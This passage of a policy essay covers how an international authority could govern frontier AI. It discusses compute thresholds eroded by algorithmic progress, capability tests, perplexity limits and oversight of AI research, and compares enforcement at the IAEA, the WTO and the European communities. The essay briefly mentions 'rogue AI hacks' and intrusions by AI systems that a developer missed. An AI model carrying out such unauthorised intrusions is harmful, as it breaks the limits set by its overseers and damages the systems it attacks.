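On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. One forecaster had estimated that the first training of a Claude Opus 4 model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but after the disclosure considered about a quarter of that more likely. An authority that relied on outside estimates could also overestimate a developer's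 compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms improve. They used the results of 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. For models from the same family, trained in the same way at different sizes, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

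Over two years, that makes a factor of 36, so a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The requirement would fall below 10²⁵ after about 15 months. If the plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon fell by the same factor, the 8 kilograms would become about 220 grams.

The sites would also become harder to spot. A developer could use about 700 H100s for 116 days instead of 25,000, and they would draw about half a megawatt, no more than a large office building. The MIRI draft treaty has the same problem. At a sixfold annual gain, its unapproved runs would reach the forbidden level in about two and a half years instead of just over four.

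The figure of six is very uncertain, mainly because it rests on only three families of models. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, which would be 2,500-fold over two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) used an older estimate of threefold a year, which is still ninefold over two years. It concluded that an authority would have to monitor more and more compute, or start with a large share of it.

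A training-compute threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise as developers build larger clusters, and some researchers have recommended raising the EU's to 10²⁶ FLOPs. One meant to cover every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. Anthropic accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that relying on 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, had already reported that the state's law did not apply to OpenAI's hack.

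David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover only large developers, which partly addresses his concern about smaller ones, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most. Sacks's and Kaplan's figures may both be right, because the largest models may use far more compute than most Claude models.

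Kaplan's disclosure worried some supporters of an international agreement. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements based on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If the strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods cut that by two-thirds, matching them would still take 10²⁶. That would require a large cluster, but with sixfold improvement a year the remaining advantage would not last long.

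Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. An authority could therefore limit a company's total compute as well as the size of single runs. But algorithms have improved significantly, which Belfield had warned would make his plans much less compelling.

### Testing models and watching research

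An alternative is to base the rules on what a model can do. An authority could let a company train as it liked and step in when tests showed a dangerous ability. Such a rule would not become outdated as training became more efficient, and it would exempt large models that posed little danger.

But evaluators can't test a model until it has had at least some training. They could test it at intervals during training, which would give some warning but would require access to unfinished models. The tests may also be inadequate. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that companies and governments expected of them.

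Since then, models have passed many of the tests that once showed their limits. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it cannot do certain dangerous things. Once a model passes every available test, the tests no longer show where its abilities end. Researchers can set it unsolved problems instead, but these are a poor substitute for a test of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

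In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, so a lower number means better prediction. Developers would agree not to train models below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. Better algorithms for the first stage also lower perplexity, so the limit would not become less effective as algorithms improve, as a compute threshold does.

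Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but noted that perplexity does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a limit would do some good but less than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game it. An authority would also have to test every company's model on the same text to compare them fairly.

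An authority could also monitor the research itself. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that share rose rapidly, an authority would know that algorithms might soon improve faster, which would make any compute threshold outdated sooner. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several independent organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have.

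Such access would be very intrusive for an international body. The better algorithms that make a threshold unreliable are also among a company's most valuable secrets, and an inspector who understood one could remember it and take it home. An American company might have to show its methods to a Chinese official, or a Chinese company to an American one. Hatz describes work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding showing that when the United States helped other countries with nuclear safety, more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because sharing it could expose sensitive information.

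Negotiators have found partial solutions to this problem before. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country may cover sensitive equipment during an inspection as long as it answers the inspectors' concerns another way. An AI authority could let evaluators publish only their conclusions, or run the tests on a computer that both sides trust. National regulators could examine the most sensitive material, although rival governments would then have to trust their reports.

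Inspection would also affect people outside the companies. Cloud records reveal what customers do with the computers they rent, and Ansari warns that oppressive governments could misuse a register of chips. An authority could limit the intrusion by closely supervising only the handful of companies at the frontier, which it could name in its rules instead of relying on a threshold. That would suit today's industry but miss a newcomer who reached the present frontier two years later with 700 chips.

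## Who would decide, who would enforce, and what would limit the body

If inspectors catch a company training a forbidden model, someone must rule that it broke the agreement, choose a penalty and impose it. International organisations usually give these jobs to different people, and an offender can go unpunished if any of them fails to act.

### From finding to consequence at the IAEA

OpenAI's founders and Guterres both suggested the IAEA as a model. Under its statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board agrees that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the breach to the UN Security Council and tells the country to correct it. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force,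 but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the decision.

Every member of the Board has one vote and none has a veto, so even a great power can lose a vote on whether a country has cheated. But the Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for equipment back, and recommend that the full membership suspend the offender by a two-thirds vote. These penalties have little effect on a country that gets little help from the agency, and such a country can also leave by giving written notice.

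An AI authority could usefully copy the IAEA's standard of proof. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains that the agency's Board does not have to prove that a country has diverted material to weapons. It can report a country when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, so a government gains nothing by shutting inspectors out and then pointing to the lack of evidence. Carlson adds that the Board cannot treat every unanswered question as proof of guilt, and that the usual test in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities. An AI authority would need a similar rule even more than the IAEA does, because a company can delete its training records in minutes.

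By 2022 the agency had reported six countries: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their past breaches themselves. North Korea and Iran are the better tests because their governments resisted.

### North Korea

North Korea began admitting IAEA inspectors in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the inspectors found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste, and asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and on 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council. Six weeks later, according to a United Nations account, the Council voted only "to invite" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

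In June 1994 the Board imposed its main penalty, stopping all technical assistance except medical aid. North Korea left the agency three days later. A deal with the United States then achieved more than the Board had. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for a promise of two modern power reactors, and IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. In January 2003 it became the first country to announce its withdrawal from the NPT, according to the International Peace Institute (2010).

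The Board reported North Korea to the Council again that February. The Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test and thirteen years after the Board's first finding. PISM's *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further* (2024) counts nine sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017, all unanimous. Even though all five permanent members agreed, the sanctions came too late to prevent a bomb and were too weak to reverse the programme.

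The agreement broke down in 2024, when Russia, which was using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions. Davenport's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (2024) points out that the sanctions remained legally binding, but the UN no longer had its own experts to report who was breaking them. IAEA inspectors have had no access to North Korea since 2009, and Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the country's enrichment plant is growing.

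### Iran

The Security Council acted faster against Iran. After the Board reported the country in 2006, the Council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for relief from those sanctions.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. If a party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but doing so would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

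On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again, because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. MyJoyOnline reported a vote of 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then stopped cooperating with the agency. In 2026 it was at war with both countries again.

Formally reporting Iran to the Security Council required a second vote, which the IAEA Board held only on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The motion passed by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against it. Since both have vetoes on the Council, it is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

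Bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, but it also left the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) unable to say how much of Iran's 60% enriched uranium survives. Iran had about 441 kilograms of it before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since the strikes. In the last quarter they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran says that safe access is impossible and that it would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

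Bombing a data centre could have the same drawback. The attack would destroy the chips, but the company might have a copy of the model elsewhere, and its government would have little reason to let inspectors look for it. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran within a day of an adverse finding. Whatever Israel's reasons for the timing, it could also make other countries more wary of admitting inspectors.

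### Retaliation in the World Trade Organization

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), the injured country imposes the penalty itself. It first takes its complaint to a panel of trade experts. If the panel finds a breach and the offender does not correct it, the injured country may raise its tariffs on the offender's goods, up to an amount that arbitrators consider equal to the harm.

A country that loses a WTO dispute cannot normally block the panel's ruling, because members adopt it unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. A similar rule applies to setting up a panel, except that the accused country may refuse once. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States did so on 24 November, objecting to a panel on its tariffs of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods. If Brazil asks again,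 the United States cannot block the panel alone.

The weak point in the WTO's dispute system is the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. Each appeal needs three judges, and members appoint judges by consensus. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear an appeal. The body now has no judges, so a country that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing. On 24 November, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. It argues that the judges invented obligations that members had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves.

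The WTO's founders made it nearly impossible for one country to block a ruling but let any country block the appointment of judges. An AI authority would have the same weakness if a single member could hold up its appointments, budget or renewal.

Retaliation also favours the strong. In 2019 arbitrators allowed the United States to penalise about $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling but was allowed to retaliate by only $21 million a year, an amount the United States could easily ignore.

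Retaliation equal to the harm would make little sense for AI. If one country trained a forbidden model, the equivalent response would be to let its rival train one too, which would increase the danger. The harm might also fall on every country, so it would be unclear which of them had the right to retaliate.

### The means of compulsion for AI

An AI authority could draw on five means of compulsion, and others would hold nearly all of them.

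| Means | Who holds it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fines on companies | Governments and the EU, wherever a company has sales or property | A government can compensate its own company or run the project itself |
| Exclusion from markets | The United States, the EU, China and other large markets | It does not reach models for internal or military use |
| Denial of chips and chip-making tools | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Chips already delivered keep working |
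| Sanctions on states | The Security Council for the whole world; the United States and the EU through their banks and trade | Vetoes can block UN sanctions, and sanctions also hurt those who impose them |
| Force, including cyberattacks | A few military powers | It risks war, and copies of a model may survive |

Chips offer the most promising leverage because a few companies control each step of their production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. American and Japanese companies make other essential tools, South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory, and TSMC in Taiwan uses these tools and memory to make leading AI chips. American export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists two features that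 make AI easier to govern than other transformative technologies: these bottlenecks, and the possibility that production may tend to concentrate in a few companies.

Withholding chips takes effect slowly, as the target's competitors move on to better hardware. Withholding chipmaking tools is slower still but does more lasting damage, because a factory also needs spare parts and servicing for the machines it already has. Neither would stop a training run already under way. Each use also gives the target a reason to build its own chip industry, as China is doing, so the threat may weaken over time. Denying chips therefore works better against a country that refuses inspections for years than in an emergency.

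The authority would have little more than its findings and its licences to enforce its rules. Members could give it some leverage in advance, for example by requiring each company to pay a large deposit that the authority could keep after a breach. Without such leverage, it could only ask a few governments to act, as the IAEA's Board does.

### When the offender is a great power

These means work well against a small country when the United States, Europe and China agree, but much less well against the governments that hold them.

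If the United States were the offender, the Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle withhold chipmaking tools and chips, and the EU could close its market. But Taiwan and most EU countries rely on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. If China were the offender, the United States would have fewer chip restrictions left to impose because it has already imposed many, and China could retaliate by withholding the rare earth metals that foreign industry needs.

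The nuclear system has never bound the great powers as tightly as other states. The NPT lets the five permanent members of the Security Council keep their nuclear weapons, and they choose which of their civilian sites the IAEA may inspect. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the IAEA is a model mainly for monitoring regional powers, because great powers have not accepted equally intrusive monitoring.

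If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the main penalty left would be retaliation by the other, as in a self-enforcing agreement. The authority could still help by issuing a finding that both sides had reason to trust. Third countries could also join the retaliation more easily once a neutral body had confirmed the breach. But even technical findings become political when the stakes are high. Iran, Russia and China said that the September report risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", and Washington or Beijing could dismiss a finding against itself in the same way.

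### Consensus, veto, majority or independent board

The body's decision rule would affect how fast it acted and who would be willing to join.

| Rule | Speed | Acceptability to the strong | Fairness to the weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Slow, since one objector can stop a decision | High | Equal on paper, but small states come under pressure to give way |
| Great-power veto | Fast if the great powers agree; otherwise there is no decision | High for those with a veto | Poor, since the rules bind everyone else more tightly |
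| Weighted majority | Fairly fast | Depends on the weights and the number of votes needed | Depends on the same things |
| Independent board | Fastest | Low, unless they influence appointments | Good if no bloc controls appointments |

Under weighted majority voting, the number of votes needed to pass a decision can matter more than the weights. Suppose the United States has 40 votes out of 100, China has 30 and the other members share the remaining 30.

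| Votes needed | Can the United States block alone? | Can China block alone? | Can the two decide without the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | No | No | Yes |
| 65 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 75 | Yes | Yes | No |

If decisions need 55 votes, outvoting the United States would take China's support and 25 of the other members' 30 votes. That gives the United States considerable protection, but not a veto. If decisions need 75 votes, either the United States or China could block them alone. The United States can already do this for the International Monetary Fund's biggest decisions, which need 85% of the votes, because it holds about 16.5%. The lower threshold would let the two powers together impose rules on everyone else. A second condition, such as a majority of all member countries, would prevent that.

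The default when a body reaches no decision matters just as much. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Russia's veto closed the North Korea panel in 2024 because the panel would expire by default. Russia could not use its veto to stop the sanctions on Iran from returning in 2025, because the default was to restore them.

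An AI authority could therefore use different rules for different decisions. An independent board could order a dangerous training run to stop for thirty days, since a mistaken order would delay the company by only a month. A weighted majority of governments could then decide whether to extend the order or impose penalties. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang also favours separate voting rules for specialised bodies. Huang would start with a general treaty and add stricter agreements as states became willing, because members with very different interests often deadlock.

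### Why the leading states would resist being outvoted

The United States and China would have more to lose from a binding vote than any other country. A majority of countries without frontier developers could vote to slow the two that have them, while giving up little themselves. Each of the two would also fear that the other's friends would decide the vote, and that a ruling might affect military projects. According to an article in The Conversation, major powers are unlikely to allow any global institution to police AI meaningfully, because the technology has military as well as civilian uses. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate.

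The United States has previously accepted rulings it could not veto. In the early 1990s, it pushed for the WTO's automatic adoption of rulings because governments that lost to it could block the result under the old system. It turned against the WTO's appeals court after deciding that the judges were exceeding their authority. A powerful state may therefore accept binding decisions if it expects to gain more from binding others than it loses by being bound, but it can withdraw its consent if that expectation changes.

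The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals is a more encouraging precedent. Its members, which include the United States and China, can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing ones. The new limits bind even those who voted against them. Members have always reached consensus instead, and the possibility of a vote may have helped. They also gave up much less than they would with AI, since the vote covers only a short list of chemicals.

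The most important inducement for a major power would be its rival's acceptance of the same limits. Hatz describes research by Boudreaux and others, who argue that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable. A serious accident might bring that about sooner. Narrow powers and a high voting threshold would also make the risk easier to accept, but they would weaken the body. A right to leave after long notice would help too, but it would limit how long the body could hold an unwilling member.

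### The dangers of concentrated power

So far the body's weakness has been the problem. Some critics worry more about what it could do if it were strong.

A government or faction that captured the authority could license its friends and block everyone else. If the authority owned the only advanced laboratory, whoever captured the authority might gain lasting power over the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States showed restraint when it briefly had the only nuclear weapons, and see no reason to expect the same of whoever first controls transformative AI.

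The usual answer is to split control. Separate organs could inspect, license and punish, and several parties could each hold a key that the laboratory needed to run its most powerful system. This would make it hard for one official or one country to take over, but it would not stop the United States and China from acting together, and the authority cannot work without their cooperation. The risk of capture is therefore a much stronger objection to an authority that owns the technology than to one that licenses it, because a captured licensing body could do great damage to competition but would not possess the technology.

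Governments could also use the authority for political repression. Records of who rents computing power could help a secret police force find dissidents, and officials could call a model unsafe because it criticised them. A narrow mandate would help by limiting the authority to catastrophic risks and barring it from judging what a model may say. Companies and individuals would also need a court where they could challenge its decisions, and the authority could forbid its staff to disclose confidential information, as the IAEA does. These protections could work well against abuse by the authority's own staff, but they would do much less against a member government that collected the same records at home and controlled its own courts.

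Stagnation is a slower danger. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because people blame them for disasters they allow but seldom for medicines that arrive ten years late. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related timing problem in which governments that regulate early may choose the wrong rules because they do not yet understand the risks. Governments that wait may find that people who resist regulation already have the technology.

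Expiry dates would force members to reconsider old restrictions, but the end of the North Korea panel shows that a single country can end oversight by vetoing its renewal. It would be safer to let specific limits, such as a cap on training compute, expire while the right to inspect continued. Members should also renew the limits by majority vote, so that no single country could demand concessions in exchange for its consent.

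A single authority could also make a mistake that nobody else could notice. If every country relied on the same flawed safety test, every dangerous model that passed it would reach the public. Splitting control would partly address this, because several independent teams could test each model and publish their disagreements. Outside scrutiny has already proved useful, as when Transluce discovered the intrusions that OpenAI had missed. But extra evaluators are better at catching a wrong approval than a wrong refusal, because if the authority forbids a model that would have been safe, nobody builds it and there is never evidence that the decision was wrong. Courts can check whether the authority followed its rules, but judges are poorly equipped to settle a scientific dispute about a model that does not exist.

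Poorer countries have a different worry, that the authority would become a club that kept advanced AI for its members. Hatz notes that critics have said the same of the nuclear system. Rotating seats are one remedy. On the IAEA's Board, 13 seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The membership elects the other 22 by region, and most of those countries must give up their seats after two years. This gives every region a voice, but the most advanced countries keep their seats.

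Huang would go further and give every country an equal vote in the main assembly. That would strengthen poorer countries but also make the United States and China more afraid of being outvoted. Huang's proposals for a technology fund and a shared pool of computing power avoid this problem because they would cost the leading states money without taking away their control.

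## How an existing organisation can be given new powers

An existing organisation that became an AI authority would start with trained staff, offices and a budget. It can already sign contracts and agreements in its own name, and its members are used to paying for it and accepting its decisions. A new organisation has to wait for its treaty. The IAEA, for example, opened in July 1957, three and a half years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the UN.

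An existing organisation also comes with its current members, voting rule and opponents. If it has 190 members, most of the countries voting on frontier AI will have no frontier developers, and if China is not a member, the organisation cannot bind Chinese companies. If governments gave the job to the WTO, they would inherit the American refusal to appoint appeal judges. A quarrel over AI could also damage the organisation's original work. If the United States left the IAEA in protest at a ruling on an AI model, nuclear inspections would lose their largest funder.

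### Five legal routes

The easiest route is to start a programme that the founding treaty already allows. The IAEA's Statute, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lets the agency acquire its own facilities and store nuclear material that members supply. The agency made little use of these clauses for half a century. In December 2010 its Board approved a reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA itself would own, for countries whose suppliers cut them off, and the uranium reached a store in Kazakhstan in 2019. The agency needed only an ordinary Board vote to use ownership, the highest of the six powers. But donors paid for the fuel voluntarily, and no country had to give anything up.

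Judges can find that an organisation has a power its treaty does not mention. In September 1948 assassins in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to its staff, for the victim as well as for itself. The UN Charter does not mention such claims, but the court ruled in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that the UN could make them. The judges reasoned that members had given the UN tasks that involve sending people into danger, and that these people could not act independently if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. Nor could the UN do its work if each claim needed joint action by "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices". The judges concluded that members must have given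 the UN the power to claim. Lawyers call this an implied power, one that the treaty does not list but that the organisation needs to carry out its duties.

*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949) denied that the UN had any implied power to bring claims on behalf of its staff. *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations* quotes Hackworth's stricter test, under which an implied power must be necessary for using a power that the treaty expressly grants. The majority's test allows much more because it starts from the organisation's duties, which are usually broad.

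Even the majority's test would probably give an AI authority only limited powers. A right to claim compensation for injured staff takes nothing from a law-abiding government, but a right to close a data centre would take away control that governments never agreed to share. In 1996 the court also refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the organisation's mandate covered the weapons' effects on health but not their legality. A health or telecommunications agency that began licensing AI models would probably face the same objection.

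The third route is a protocol, a separate treaty attached to an existing one. It binds only the countries that join it, so objectors cannot hold up the others, but the countries most in need of restraint can stay out. In 1985 governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer that limited no chemicals, and two years later they added the limits in the Montreal Protocol. In Völkerrechtsblog, Huang recommends the same order for AI.

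Amending an organisation's founding treaty can bind even members that oppose the change. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute needs a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, and then ratification by two-thirds of the members. It then applies to all of them, although a member that objects may leave. In 1999 the Conference approved a modest amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but the Board still has 35 because too few governments have ratified the change. An amendment that let the agency inspect AI companies would be far more controversial.

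Finally, an old organisation can host a new one. In 1991 the World Bank set up the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. Many of those countries disliked the Bank's voting system, which favours rich members. In 1994 governments gave the Facility its own council, where a contested decision needs the support of 60% of the member countries and donors who provide 60% of the money. The Bank still houses the staff and looks after the funds. Hosting therefore lets governments choose the members and voting rule afresh, but a hosted AI body with real powers would need its own treaty, which is the slowest part of founding any organisation. *International AI Institutions* mentions a related idea from Erdélyi and Goldsmith, who suggest starting informally and adding structure later, as governments did over the 47 years it took to turn a trade agreement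 into the WTO.

### How the IAEA's powers grew

The first IAEA inspectors could check very little. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), the agency first applied safeguards in 1959, at a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. The first general rules, in 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. They applied only to material and equipment that a country had obtained through the agency or had asked it to monitor, so the same country could lawfully run another reactor without inspection.

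The NPT closed most of this gap. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate drafts of a treaty the following year. By August 1967 these were identical, except that the article on inspections had been left blank. The final text of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Governments did not have to amend the IAEA's Statute, because it already let the agency apply safeguards under any treaty whose parties asked for them. A committee of nearly 50 countries then needed 82 meetings to write the model safeguards agreement.

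For the next twenty years inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under these comprehensive safeguards, had been running a secret weapons programme. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, some of the work had taken place in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting.

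The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began with reforms that needed no new treaty. In 1992 its Board reaffirmed the agency's right to demand a special inspection anywhere in a country under comprehensive safeguards if it suspected undeclared nuclear work. Carlson and colleagues explain that a programme launched the next year divided the remaining reforms by whether they required new legal authority. Existing agreements allowed inspectors to arrive at declared sites unannounced and take samples there for traces of secret work, but inspectors needed new authority to demand fuller declarations and to visit other nuclear-related places routinely. The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, gave them that authority in each country that accepted it.

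By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 countries (IAEA, 2025). But Hiroshima for Peace quotes the principle that joining is "the sovereign decision of any State", and some of the most worrying countries have stayed out. North Korea never signed, and Iran signed in 2003 but did not ratify. Even with wider access, the agency can be slow to reach conclusions. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency has concluded for 75 countries that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but is still evaluating 63 others that have accepted both comprehensive safeguards and the protocol.

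Members resisted when they thought the staff were extending the agency's powers on their own. In 2012 several countries complained that the Board had not formally approved the staff's new method of assessing each country as a whole, and said the method could lead to politically motivated findings. The dispute lasted two years, until the General Conference required the staff to keep strictly to existing agreements. An AI agency would face this problem more often, because its methods would have to change faster.

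### From coal and steel to the European Union

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. His text, reproduced in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* (1950), calls the plan "one limited but decisive point" and says the Authority's decisions will bind its members. Arms factories depended on coal and steel, so under the plan neither country could secretly prepare for war against the other. France also wanted reliable supplies of German coal, while West Germany wanted equal treatment and an end to Allied controls on its industry. The United States encouraged the plan. Britain stayed out because it would not commit in advance to a binding authority.

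All six parliaments approved the treaty by strong majorities, according to Lumen Learning's *European Unification*, and it took effect in July 1952. CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) protected the High Authority from the influence of governments and companies. No more than two of its nine members could have the same nationality. None could hold an interest in a coal or steel business during their term or for three years afterwards. An AI authority could copy this rule to stop its officials from moving straight to the companies they had regulated.

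The treaty also limited the kind of obstruction that later paralysed the WTO's appeals. In later rounds of appointments, a government could veto candidates. But once it had rejected two people for a single vacancy, another government could challenge any further veto before the Community's court, which could cancel it as abusive. The High Authority also had its own income, from a levy on coal and steel production.

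These protections did not help the High Authority when the largest members were united against it. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, it asked the council of national ministers to declare a crisis so that it could limit production, but France, West Germany and Italy refused.

The Community grew into the European Union mainly through further treaties, which every member had to ratify. In 1957 the six governments founded the European Economic Community, which covered most of the economy, and Euratom, which covered nuclear energy. The Economic Community's Commission was weaker than the High Authority, because national ministers had to approve the most important laws. A single Commission took over the work of all three communities in 1967.

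The Court of Justice added to these powers in 1963 and 1964 by ruling that Community law could give people and companies rights directly and that it overrode national law, although the treaty did not plainly say so. Governments found majority voting harder to accept. France boycotted meetings for about seven months from mid-1965, and for the next two decades members seldom outvoted a government that claimed a vital interest. A new treaty in 1987 extended majority voting to most laws on the common market, and the European Union came into being in 1993.

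### What the two bodies needed

Both organisations gained powers after a shock. The Second World War led to the High Authority, and Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol. Mayhew (2023) finds that safeguards have mostly changed in reaction to outside events, although the agency can sometimes act first. But a shock was not always enough. The Korean War prompted France to propose a European army in 1950, and the six governments signed a treaty to create one, but the French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954.

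The strongest members also had to share an interest and consent, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the NPT. An article in the IAEA's bulletin links wider acceptance of safeguards in the early 1990s to the end of the Cold War. But the superpowers mostly agreed to inspections of other countries. France and West Germany put their own industries under the High Authority, which is much closer to what an AI authority would ask of the United States and China. They did so with American encouragement, but no outside power has comparable influence over the United States or China.

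These histories also suggest that converting an existing body may not be faster than creating a new one. Governments took 26 months from Schuman's proposal to create a new body that could give orders to companies. The IAEA took six years after the discovery in Iraq to offer wider inspections, and then only to countries that volunteered. Conversion saves the time needed to hire and train staff, but the strongest members must still agree to it. If the United States and China did agree, they might found a new body fairly quickly.

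### The five tests

A candidate for the role of AI authority should face five tests, both as it stands and with any powers it could realistically gain:

1. Who belongs? The United States and China matter most.
2. Whom can it bind? It may be able to bind only governments, or companies as well, and its decisions may or may not apply to members that voted against them.
3. What can it inspect? An AI authority would need access to data centres, records and unreleased models without asking permission for each visit.
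4. How can it compel? It needs penalties of its own, or members that will reliably impose them.
5. How fast can it decide? A large training run may last only a few months, so a body that takes a year to reach a decision would be too late to stop it.

Neither the IAEA nor the original Coal and Steel Community would pass all five tests. The IAEA has the necessary members but weaker powers than the Community, which covered far fewer countries.

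| Test | IAEA today | Coal and Steel Community in 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Most countries, including the United States and China | Six western European countries |
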